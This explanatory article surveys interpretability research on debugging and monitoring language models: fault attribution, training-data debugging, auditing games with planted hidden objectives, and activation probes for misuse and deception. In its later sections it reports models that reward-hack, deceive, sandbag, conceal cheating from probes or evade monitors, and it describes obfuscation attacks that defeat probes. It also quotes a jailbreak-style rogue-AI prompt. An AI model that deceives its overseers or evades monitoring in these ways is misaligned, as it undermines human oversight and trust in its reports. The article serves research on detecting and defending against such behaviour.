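Dupre la Tour and Mossing estimate this change for 2 million latents with a first-order Taylor approximation, much as Monitor does for neurons. If g_t is the gradient of L with respect to a_t, the loss changes along the latent's direction at the rate g_t · d_i, so

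ΔL ≈ −(g_t · d_i) × ((a_t − ā) · d_i)

The reference value is an average, whereas Monitor uses zero, but this estimate can also be badly wrong for large changes.

The researchers average this attribution over the prompt's tokens, do the same for C′, and subtract. The prompt's activations are identical in both cases because the completion comes later, so only the gradients differ. Suppose a latent's value is 2 above average, and the rate is −0.2 for the bad completion and −0.05 for the good one. The attributions are 0.4 and 0.1, a difference of 0.3. A latent that keeps the text grammatical helps both completions about equally, so its difference is close to zero. Averaging over many pairs of completions removes much of the remaining noise.

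Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried this on two faulty models. The first had learned inaccurate health information and become broadly misaligned, and they collected 35 pairs of completions from it. The second sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, and they collected 148 pairs. For each fault, they took the 100 latents with the largest difference in attribution and tested each by steering, subtracting it in the faulty model and adding it in a healthy one.

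They also ran this test on the 100 latents whose activation differed most between the faulty and the healthy model. For both faults, the attribution list contained more latents that changed the behaviour, and their average effect was larger. So attribution is the better way to choose candidates. It also needs only one model, although half of the steering test still used a second model.

The scores are less precise for individual latents. The formula uses only the latents' directions, not the autoencoder's encoder, and 2 million directions must overlap in a space with far fewer dimensions. Latents with similar directions therefore get similar scores, even if only one of them was active.

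### One latent behind two faults

The same latent ranked first on both attribution lists. It promotes words such as "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and it responds most strongly to heated political argument. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature. It had the strongest effect of all the latents they tested, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. A cartoonish villain and an assistant that gushes over a user's bad idea share an over-the-top tone, though the two faults seem very different.

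Programmers also sometimes trace two failures to one cause. If two programs call the same faulty function in a shared library, correcting one line repairs both. That line is wrong because the function doesn't do what its documentation describes. But the provocative latent isn't faulty in itself, and a model probably needs something like it to write a villain's speech or summarise an angry editorial. The fault is that the latent is active in the wrong conversations, and its place at the top of the list doesn't explain why. An attribution graph might explain this for one prompt, but the fault occurs on many.

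Suppressing the latent everywhere could reduce both faults but make the model worse at fiction, which neither test would detect. The increases of 53% and 40% come from adding the latent to healthy models, so they show that it can cause these faults, just as setting "size" to a wrong number would break a correct sorting program. The improvement when researchers subtract such latents from the faulty models is better evidence that the latent actually caused the faults. Many latents on the two lists produced some improvement when subtracted, whereas line 36 accounted for the whole failure in the sorting program.

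### Tracing a fault to its training data

If training has made a latent active in the wrong conversations, the next place to look is the training data. Few companies publish theirs, but Ai2, a non-profit research institute, releases the training data, recipes and intermediate versions of its Olmo models. Researchers at Goodfire used this material, with models from 7 to 70 billion parameters, to develop a method they call predictive data debugging. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, and Ai2 published its own account in September.

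The main dataset, Dolci, has about 260,000 preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to make the preferred answers more probable relative to the rejected ones. The pairs don't record why one answer was better, so the model may learn anything that preferred answers tend to have in common. For example, if preferred answers contain more emojis than rejected ones, the model may learn to use emojis.

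Bhalla and colleagues predict what a dataset will teach before they train on it:

1. Run a sparse autoencoder on both answers in each pair, and group latents that tend to be active together into concepts.
2. Group the pairs by topic, ignoring which answer was preferred.
3. Within each topic, score each concept. It gets +1 for a pair if it appears only in the preferred answer, −1 if it appears only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise.
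4. Compare the concept's average score in that topic with its average in the rest of the dataset.

Suppose that among stories about crime, only the rejected answer contains a refusal in 50% of the pairs, and only the preferred answer does in 10%. The average score for refusals is then −0.4. If the average is +0.05 in the rest of the dataset, the difference is −0.45, and training will probably make the model refuse less often when a request is framed as a crime story. The comparison in step 4 is necessary because preferred answers may be longer, and so contain more of every concept.

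The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci and measured how often each concept appeared in its answers before and after. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in these changes (R² of 0.9). A second version of the method, which looks for changes on particular kinds of prompt, reached an R² of only 0.58. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the lower score to how rare many of these kinds of prompt are, at only about 0.1% of the data, or roughly 260 pairs.

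The lower figure is more relevant to debugging, because developers will notice a change that affects every answer but can easily miss one that affects only unusual questions. Both figures come from prompts in Dolci itself, so they don't show how well the method predicts a model's behaviour on other prompts.

The method found faults that matter. Training on Dolci improved the models' general ability but made them more likely to comply with harmful requests. The researchers traced part of the increase in compliance to preference pairs in which a fictional setting excused the request, the preferred answer played along, and the rejected answer refused. One prompt told the model to play a rogue AI in a world without ethics and find a dealer for an illegal substance.

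They also found a group of fan-fiction requests in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the nearby fish. The preferred answers described the scene in vivid detail, and after training the model wrote such scenes enthusiastically. The fault is trivial, but no one would have written a test for it. Finding it is therefore closer to what Majors and her co-authors call observability than most work on known faults is.

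### Which repairs worked

Once developers know which pairs teach a fault, they can delete the pairs or the offending words in them. They can also leave the data alone and change the reward, the number that training tries to increase:

r′ = r − λs

Here r is the original reward, s measures how strongly an answer expresses the unwanted concept, and λ sets the strength of the correction. If refusing less often earns extra reward, a large enough λ removes that incentive. Bhalla and colleagues call this reward shaping. They also tried steering the model during training, and adding a prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour. The prompt is meant to make the model associate the behaviour with that prompt and stop showing it when the prompt is absent.

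| Fault | Result of the best repair |
|---|---|
| Talk of goblins, which the researchers had planted in 5% of the examples and which spread to about half of the answers | Much less frequent |
| Compliance with harmful requests | Refusals rose, and the models kept much of their gain in general ability |
| Invented web links on sensitive topics | Fewer, but still more than before DPO |
| Flattering users who propose nonsensical physics | Lower on average, but the difference could be chance |
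| Writing questionable fan fiction | Lower on average, but the difference could be chance |
| Naming the test that a question came from | Lower on average, but the difference could be chance |

The researchers located the data behind all six faults but clearly repaired only the first two. The fan fiction persisted even after they filtered out matching examples. They then found a much larger group of similar stories in the data for an earlier training stage. DPO seems to have strengthened an existing habit, and other examples of fan fiction may have been enough to do that. The flattery was also hard to isolate, because the model was sycophantic on other subjects before DPO.

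Repairs also had side effects. In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to reduce one formatting habit at a time, such as bold text. A program could count the results exactly, so they didn't need a rubric. Emojis, tables and dashes usually declined along with the targeted habit. Corrections based on sparse autoencoder latents were more selective but reduced the targeted habit less.

Other attempts to trace faults to data have had mixed results. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports a clear success with Olmo 2 7B, which had learned from DPO to comply with certain harmful requests. Probes identified the responsible examples, and retraining without them significantly reduced the behaviour. According to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026), two Georgia Tech researchers studied where Olmo's social reasoning comes from using influence functions, which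 estimate how much each training document shaped a given answer.

The Alignment Forum post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports a less encouraging result for supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The researchers used probes, a language model as judge, and variants of Goodfire's method to score 25,000 examples for their likely contribution to each behaviour. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model and compared the outcome with removing examples at random. Many behaviours came back even when the model trained only on coding or only on reasoning. The researchers' best guess is that no small set of examples teaches these behaviours, and that almost any such training shifts the model into acting like an assistant, which brings the behaviours with it. Refusal was the main exception.

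Both of Goodfire's successes with real faults also concern refusals. The choice to refuse or comply may be unusually easy to trace, because it is a single decision on which the two answers in a pair often differ. The same success may not carry over to a fault such as general flattery.

### Whether the location of a fault shows where to repair it

Programmers expect to repair a fault where they find it. Research on factual knowledge has cast doubt on this expectation for language models. In a method called causal tracing, researchers garble the name in a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", then restore the original activations in one place at a time to see which restoration brings back "Paris". Early users of the method successfully edited the weights in the layers it identified.

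In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing explained why edits worked. They found that the tracing result for a fact was almost useless for predicting the best layer to edit. Edits could work well even in layers where tracing had found little, because tracing finds where information passes during a run, while an edit only has to override the output somewhere along the way.

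Later work suggests that the success of a repair depends on what researchers locate. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Phillip Guo and colleagues (2024) identified the components that look up a fact and changed only those. Their edits held up better when the question took another form, and were harder to undo with further training, than edits to components chosen by their effect on the output.

Another complication is self-repair, in which later layers compensate for a part that a researcher has removed. Thomas McGrath and colleagues called this the "Hydra effect" in 2023. Suppose an attention head adds 2 to the score of the correct token. When a researcher sets the head's output to zero, later layers may add 1.4 more than before, so the score falls by only 0.6. The researcher could conclude that the head hardly matters, even though it added 2 to the score in the original run.

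Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda (2024) found self-repair in several families of models and identified two causes. Removing a part changes the length of the residual stream vector, so the rescaling before the output can make the remaining contributions larger. Some neurons also normally lower the leading answer's score, and they lower it less when that answer is already weaker. The compensation was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the original effect, so a correction factor can't fix the problem.

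Web services compensate for failures too, for example by sending requests to a backup server. But engineers designed the backup and can log when it takes over. In a language model, researchers discover the compensation only if they also measure the later layers.

Bhalla and colleagues saw a similar effect during training. They steered a model toward refusal while it trained on preferred answers that complied with harmful requests. Afterward, the model responded less to the refusal direction than before, as if training had compensated for the steering. Steering worked better when they applied it to the rejected answers, which contained the refusals.

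A repair can also succeed without locating the cause. Wang and colleagues repaired a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, using a method that didn't require knowing about the toxic persona latent. They fine-tuned the model on about 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment score fell from 17.7% to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead reduced the score to 0.5%. The model fine-tuned on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one fine-tuned on secure code, so that repair mostly stopped the fault from spreading and left more of the original problem in place. Wang and colleagues warn that other kinds of misalignment may not be so easy to reverse.

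### Whether internals reveal faults that testing misses

Inspecting a model's internals is most valuable when it reveals faults that ordinary tests don't. To measure this, researchers hide a fault in a model and ask others to find it.

Anthropic ran a blind auditing game of this kind in 2025. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective to get high scores from the systems that rate answers during training, even by exploiting their errors. Four teams tried to discover the objective. The three with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed. Four teams are too few to settle the question, and the successful ones also searched the training data and tested the model's behaviour, so the game doesn't isolate what looking at activations contributed.

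In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the test much larger. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They combined two methods of planting each behaviour with two methods of training the models not to confess, which gave 56 models. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, investigated each one and submitted ten guesses, succeeding if any was right.

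The agent could always chat with the model, and in most tests it had one other tool. Black-box tools use only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box tools use its internals.

| Additional tool | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text outside the chat format, with a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
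| Continuing an answer whose first words are fixed, with a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Steering toward honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results. Without the helper, the same three black-box techniques did no better than chatting. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing. On models that had learned from example conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit for any group.

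Part of the problem was the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a "tool-to-agent gap", where a tool can produce useful evidence without helping the agent that uses it. The agent sometimes underused a tool, couldn't distinguish the relevant latents from noise, or failed to form a hypothesis from what it saw. A more capable investigator might therefore learn more from the same tools. The scoring was also lenient, since it didn't penalize nine false accusations if the tenth was correct, whereas in a real audit someone would have to check all ten.

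Planted faults may also differ from natural ones. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compares models that learned a quirk, such as mentioning Italian food, during normal preference training with models that learned it in a separate round afterwards. It concludes that the training method strongly affects how easy the models are to interpret. *How to train your model organism* (2026) finds that black-box audits succeed more often the more a model talks about its planted bias, with a correlation of 0.79. Part of black-box tools' lead may therefore come from models that mention their own faults. Inspecting internals should help most with faults that a model never mentions, but when AuditBench's models were trained more strongly not to confess, they became harder to audit with white-box tools as well.

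The evidence for inspecting internals is better when researchers already know what to look for. When Wang and colleagues mixed 5% bad examples into a fine-tuning dataset, the toxic persona latent became noticeably more active, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Clear misalignment appeared only once 25% of the examples were bad for health advice, and 75% for code. The latent was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, which scored 0% on the same test but was more deceptive on others. This would have given developers an early warning, but one they could recognise only because researchers had already studied the latent in models with the full fault.

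### Silico and the alchemy objection

Goodfire makes the strongest claim for the software analogy. In April 2026 it launched Silico, a commercial platform with the slogan "Build AI models the way you write software". According to Goodfire's publication of the same name, customers can use Silico to diagnose a model's failures, find spurious correlations behind its predictions and check its internals for problems such as too little training. An AI agent plans and runs the experiments. Goodfire is also building predictive data debugging into the platform.

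Goodfire aims to move AI training "from alchemy to precision engineering", according to its *Understand and debug your AI model*. Leonard Bereska, an interpretability researcher at the University of Amsterdam, objects that Silico only adds "precision to the alchemy" and that better measurements don't turn trial and error into engineering.

The results with Dolci mostly support Bereska, at least on repairs. Goodfire did more than guess, since it predicted broad changes accurately and found examples that no one would have thought to look for. But its researchers had to try several repairs for each fault to see which worked, whereas the programmer who corrected line 36 could tell in advance that the fix would work. Goodfire partly concedes this by listing a broader range of fixable issues as its first priority. Its long-term goal is to let developers write the specification that debugging currently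 lacks, in ordinary language, and then predict which data would produce a model that meets it.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times during that period, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* (2026). Goodfire reportedly turned down an acquisition.

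OpenAI's announcement *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November) names Goodfire as one of four outside groups that will assess its models from within the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's description of Goodfire's task as "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers to use in improving safety, though Goodfire will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work, which makes it weaker as independent oversight. The work is a better test of debugging than planted goblins, because the faults will be ones that OpenAI's own engineers need to fix.

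## Monitoring internal values in deployed models

An audit examines a model once, but a deployed model keeps receiving new requests, and its operator wants to know about a harmful request in time to act. Software teams meet the same need with dashboards and alerts.

### From a metric to an alert

A typical dashboard for a web service shows the error rate, which is the share of requests that failed in the past five minutes. The service attaches a status code to every failure, so anyone who counts gets the same percentage. If the rate stays above a threshold the team has picked, say 1%, a program alerts the engineer on call, who might undo the latest update.

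Inference engines such as vLLM already report how busy the GPU is and how much memory it uses, as Yu and colleagues note. These metrics can all look normal while the model gives false answers.

The neural counterpart of a software metric is the score that a probe computes from activations. As in software monitoring, the system raises an alert when the score crosses a threshold, and a person or an automated process responds. Interest in probes has grown partly because the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models' visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing.

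### How a linear probe works

The simplest probe is linear. It takes an activation vector a, usually the residual stream at one token, and computes

s = σ(w·a + b)

The vector w contains a weight for each entry of a, b is a constant, and σ is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a has three entries, (2, −1, 0.5), with w = (1, 0.5, 2) and b = −1.5. The weighted sum is 2 − 0.5 + 1 = 2.5. Adding b gives 1, so the score is σ(1) ≈ 0.73.

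Developers train a probe on labelled examples:

1. Collect texts and give each a label y, for instance 1 for an attempt to break into a computer and 0 for harmless work.
2. Run the model on the texts and record the activations at a chosen layer.
3. Adjust w and b to reduce the loss −y log s − (1 − y) log(1 − s), averaged over the examples. For a text labelled 1, a score of 0.73 gives a loss of 0.31 and a score of 0.1 gives 2.30.
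4. Run the probe on harmless texts that it hasn't seen and choose a threshold. To get a false-alarm rate of 1%, take the score that only 1% of these texts exceed.

The model doesn't change, and training the probe means fitting only a few thousand numbers. Running the probe adds almost no computation because the model already computes the activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, the residual stream vector has 4,096 entries, so a probe on one layer needs 4,096 multiplications per token, about a two-millionth of what the model needs. The GPU can compute the score directly, which avoids most of the data transfer that causes DMI-Lib's overhead of about 6% on a live server.

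Labelled examples are the expensive part of building a detector, but some detectors don't need them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose single neurons as detectors by looking at what activates them and what they add to the output. The neurons generally found harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They might serve as a stopgap when a new kind of misuse appears and nobody has collected examples yet.

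### From tokens to conversations

A probe scores every token, but an operator has to decide about a whole answer or session. The monitor therefore has to combine the token scores into one, and how it combines them affects what it misses.

Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens, and 20 consecutive tokens describe how to steal a password. The probe gives those 20 a score of 0.95 and all the others 0.02. The average over the answer is about 0.04, so a monitor that uses the average would miss the passage. A monitor that uses the maximum, 0.95, would catch it but would also react to a single stray token. A compromise is to average over a sliding window of 20 tokens and take the highest result. The harmful passage still gets 0.95, while one stray token at 0.95 among harmless neighbours gets only 0.07. Some probes also learn how to pool the scores, giving more weight to the tokens that matter most.

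False alarms are more likely in long sessions. If one harmless token in a million exceeds the alarm threshold at random, a session of 10,000 tokens has a 1% chance of a false alarm, and one of 100,000 tokens has a nearly 10% chance. A threshold that developers chose using short conversations can therefore be far too low for an AI agent that works for hours.

### Probes in use

Companies have used probes in production since at least 2025. In October of that year, Goodfire described deploying them with Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, to detect personal data. Those probes took sparse autoencoder latents as input instead of raw activations.

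Goodfire's October 2026 monitors run on Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and look for hacking. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, American and British government evaluators had given Kimi K3 access to a deliberately vulnerable company network, and it completed a 32-step attack in one of 10 attempts. Moonshot later released the weights, so other companies can run and monitor the model themselves.

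Goodfire reported that its monitors caught 93% of malicious hacking sessions. Monitoring a million exchanges cost about $185, compared with roughly $200,000 to have a language model read them.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both described their own systems in January 2026. In each, a probe examines all the traffic and a language model checks what the probe flags. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* compares the two designs:

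| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Layers the probe reads | All | One in the middle |
| Text it covers | The user's message and the model's answer | The user's message only |
| Misuse it looks for | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Hacking |

Anthropic's system did well against people hired to defeat it. In Google DeepMind's tests, known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method. Google DeepMind's probes aren't necessarily worse, because harmful requests about hacking are harder to identify. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to produce a nerve agent, but a request to scan a network for weak passwords could come from an attacker or from the network's owner. It also resembles the ordinary programming requests that make up much of a model's work.

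All of these systems watch for misuse by people. OpenAI also uses probes to watch its own agents. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 29 October 2026) describes a layered system for the company's internal traffic. Activation probes are layer 0, followed by a model that reviews what the agent did, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation, and human responders. According to *Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough*, the probes score every token the model produces and pass worrying cases upward.

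This monitoring takes significant computation. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, that the company was putting new monitoring in place after pausing some of its training. A linear probe needs very little computation, so most of the 20% probably comes from running models that read and investigate.

### Why most alerts are false

Besides a monitor's detection rate, such as Goodfire's 93%, an operator needs to know how often it flags harmless sessions. This false positive rate matters more when harmful sessions are rare.

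If 100 of a service's million sessions are malicious, a probe that catches 93% of them produces 93 true alerts. If it also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless sessions, it produces 9,999 false alerts, so fewer than one alert in 100 is real. A person who spends 10 minutes on each alert would need almost 1,700 hours to check them all.

Adding a more expensive second check changes this considerably. Suppose a language model reads only the sessions that the probe flagged, and correctly classifies 90% of the malicious ones and 99% of the harmless ones. The table uses Goodfire's prices and treats each session as a single exchange.

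| Method | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe only | 93 | 9,999 | 0.9% | $185 |
| Language model only | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | $200,000 |
| Probe, then language model | 84 | 100 | 46% | $2,200 |

The language model alone is no better than the probe here, because it has the same false-alarm rate on the same million sessions. The improvement comes from requiring both to flag a session. A person can check the remaining 184 alerts in about 31 hours, but the combined system misses 16 malicious sessions instead of seven.

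The figures in the table are based on the optimistic assumption that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. The sessions that a hacking probe wrongly flags will include many from security professionals testing their own networks, and these are also the sessions a language model is most likely to misjudge. If the second check clears only 90% of the false alerts, about 1,000 false alerts remain and only 8% of the remaining alerts are real. An operator should therefore test the second check on sessions that the probe has flagged, not on ordinary traffic.

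Anthropic's figures suggest that a well-tuned system can do much better than 1%. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report that their combination of probes and larger classifiers refused 0.05% of real traffic while using a fortieth of the computing power of an earlier version. That rate would be 500 refusals in a million, including any that were justified. Unlike alerts that page an engineer, refusals don't need anyone to read them, but each wrong one annoys a customer.

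### Inputs unlike the training data

These calculations treat the two error rates as fixed, but developers measure them on test data, and the rates may change if users send other kinds of input. Several groups have therefore tested probes on inputs that differ from the training examples.

In a study that Sisodia summarises, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt of UC Berkeley trained probes to recognise names, countries and occupations in a model's activations. A further step linked the ones that belonged together, producing statements such as "Greg is a nurse". The probes were trained on simple English templates but also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. Their score was within 10% of the score from asking a model directly. When the researchers used planted instructions or a hidden trigger to make the model answer falsely, the probes' statements were more accurate than the model's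 answers.

Probes for deception have also worked in situations unlike those they were trained on. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained probes on simple cases, such as Llama 3.3 70B following an instruction to be honest or to lie, then tested them on more realistic ones, in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers. The researchers still did not consider this enough for a robust defence. If far fewer than 1% of conversations are deceptive, most flags at that threshold would be false alarms.

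In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) trained probes on artificial conversations, and the probes worked well on real ones. They performed about as well as medium-sized language models while using roughly a millionth of the compute.

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones. New ways of pooling the tokens fixed much of this, but the probes handled other changes in the inputs well only when the training data was also varied.

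So probes can learn something more general than the wording of their examples. But each study tested only a few kinds of change that its researchers had thought of, and an attacker can look for others. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey et al., 2024) describes attacks that search for inputs that evade detection. These attacks could often reduce a harmfulness probe's detection rate from 100% to zero, while the model still complied with 90% of the harmful requests. Attackers have an advantage if they can use a model's weights to calculate their prompts, as anyone can with an open model.

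### What a deception score measures

Processor load is the share of time a processor was busy. Engineers can disagree about whether 80% is too high but not about what it means, because the definition describes the measurement and there is no separate "true load" that the meter might have missed.

The meaning of a score labelled "deception" depends on the examples that someone labelled as deceptive, so it lacks the fixed definition of a software metric. A probe trained on a model that was following instructions to lie may have learned to detect the instruction instead of the lying. In that case it would give a high score to a harmless story about a con artist and a low one to a lie that nobody asked for. Two companies could train probes on different examples, call both scores "deception" and get opposite results for the same answer. To find out which was right, someone would have to read the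 answer and decide whether it was deceptive.

Scores are easy to misread because the chance of an attack also depends on how common attacks are. In training data where half the examples are attacks, a score of 0.99 may correspond to roughly a 99% chance of an attack, which means that the evidence favours an attack by 99 to 1. In traffic where only one session in 10,000 is an attack, the same evidence gives a chance of about 1%.

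A probe may also add less than its access to the model's activations suggests. *Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough* points out that it may partly pick up evidence already in the text. If a user has typed "help me break into this server", the activations will reflect that, but a keyword search would also find it. Researchers can check for this by training a classifier on the text alone with the same labels. If it does as well as the probe, reading the activations has revealed nothing hidden, though the probe may still be worth using because it takes so little compute.

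A probe tests only for what its training labels mark, so it is a tool for monitoring rather than observability. If an agent misunderstands a request and deletes a customer's database, a hacking probe probably won't flag it. An operator can later train a new probe and run it on saved sessions to look for similar cases, but only after someone has noticed the accident and labeled examples of it.

### When the model changes

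A processor meter still measures load after a software update, but a probe's weights match the activations of one version of a model, and further training can move those activations. If training rotates the direction that represents hacking by 60 degrees, the probe picks up only half of the signal, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5.

Smaller changes can also do damage without producing an error message. Suppose the weighted sums for harmless sessions follow a bell curve, and the developers set the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the average, which gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. If retraining moves the average up by half a standard deviation, the rate rises to 3.4%, and a million harmless sessions produce 34,000 false alerts instead of 10,000. If the average moves down, false alerts become rarer, and the operator may think the monitor has improved when it is missing more attacks.

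Developers currently train probes once and set the thresholds by hand, which Sisodia lists as a weakness. How often retraining a model breaks a probe probably depends on how much the retraining changes the model. Shone and Dunlap found in a case study that light fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in the original training, so it may do little harm. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives a reward for success, can change more. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) trained models on programming tasks that the models could pass by cheating on the tests. The models' activations drifted during training until a deception probe no longer recognised some of the cheating, even when the training took no account of the probe.

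A developer can update the probe for each new version of the model by running that version on the saved labelled examples and fitting the probe again before release, as programmers rerun their tests after every change. Refitting the probe takes little compute. But the examples are texts that the old version wrote or received, so the developer will need new ones if the new version misbehaves in new ways.

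### Training a model against its own monitor

Developers who have a probe that detects false statements may be tempted to reward a model for keeping the probe's score low. Goodfire did this with a probe that detects hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes up. It used the probe both to steer the model while it answers and as a source of reward in further training. Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath of Goodfire discuss the probe in *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution.

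The model may learn to keep the score low without making fewer false statements. Similarly, programmers who are paid for a low error rate can earn the money by fixing errors or by no longer reporting them. Balsam and McGrath accept the concern, and in the interview they agree that "paranoia is a way of life" in this kind of research. OpenAI's account of its monitoring also has a section on how to monitor agents without encouraging them to evade the monitoring.

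Taufeeque and colleagues found that models trained with a penalty from a probe sometimes became honest instead of learning to evade it. Others learned to write justifications for their cheating that the probe scored as harmless. The honest outcome required a strong penalty from the probe and a second penalty that kept the model close to its original behaviour.

Developers can also run the probe on a frozen copy of the original model as it reads the new model's answers. Training then can't lower the score by changing the new model's activations alone. It can still lower the score by changing the answers, either to true statements or to false ones that happen to score low. To tell these apart, developers need a check that wasn't used in training, such as having people fact-check a sample of the statements.
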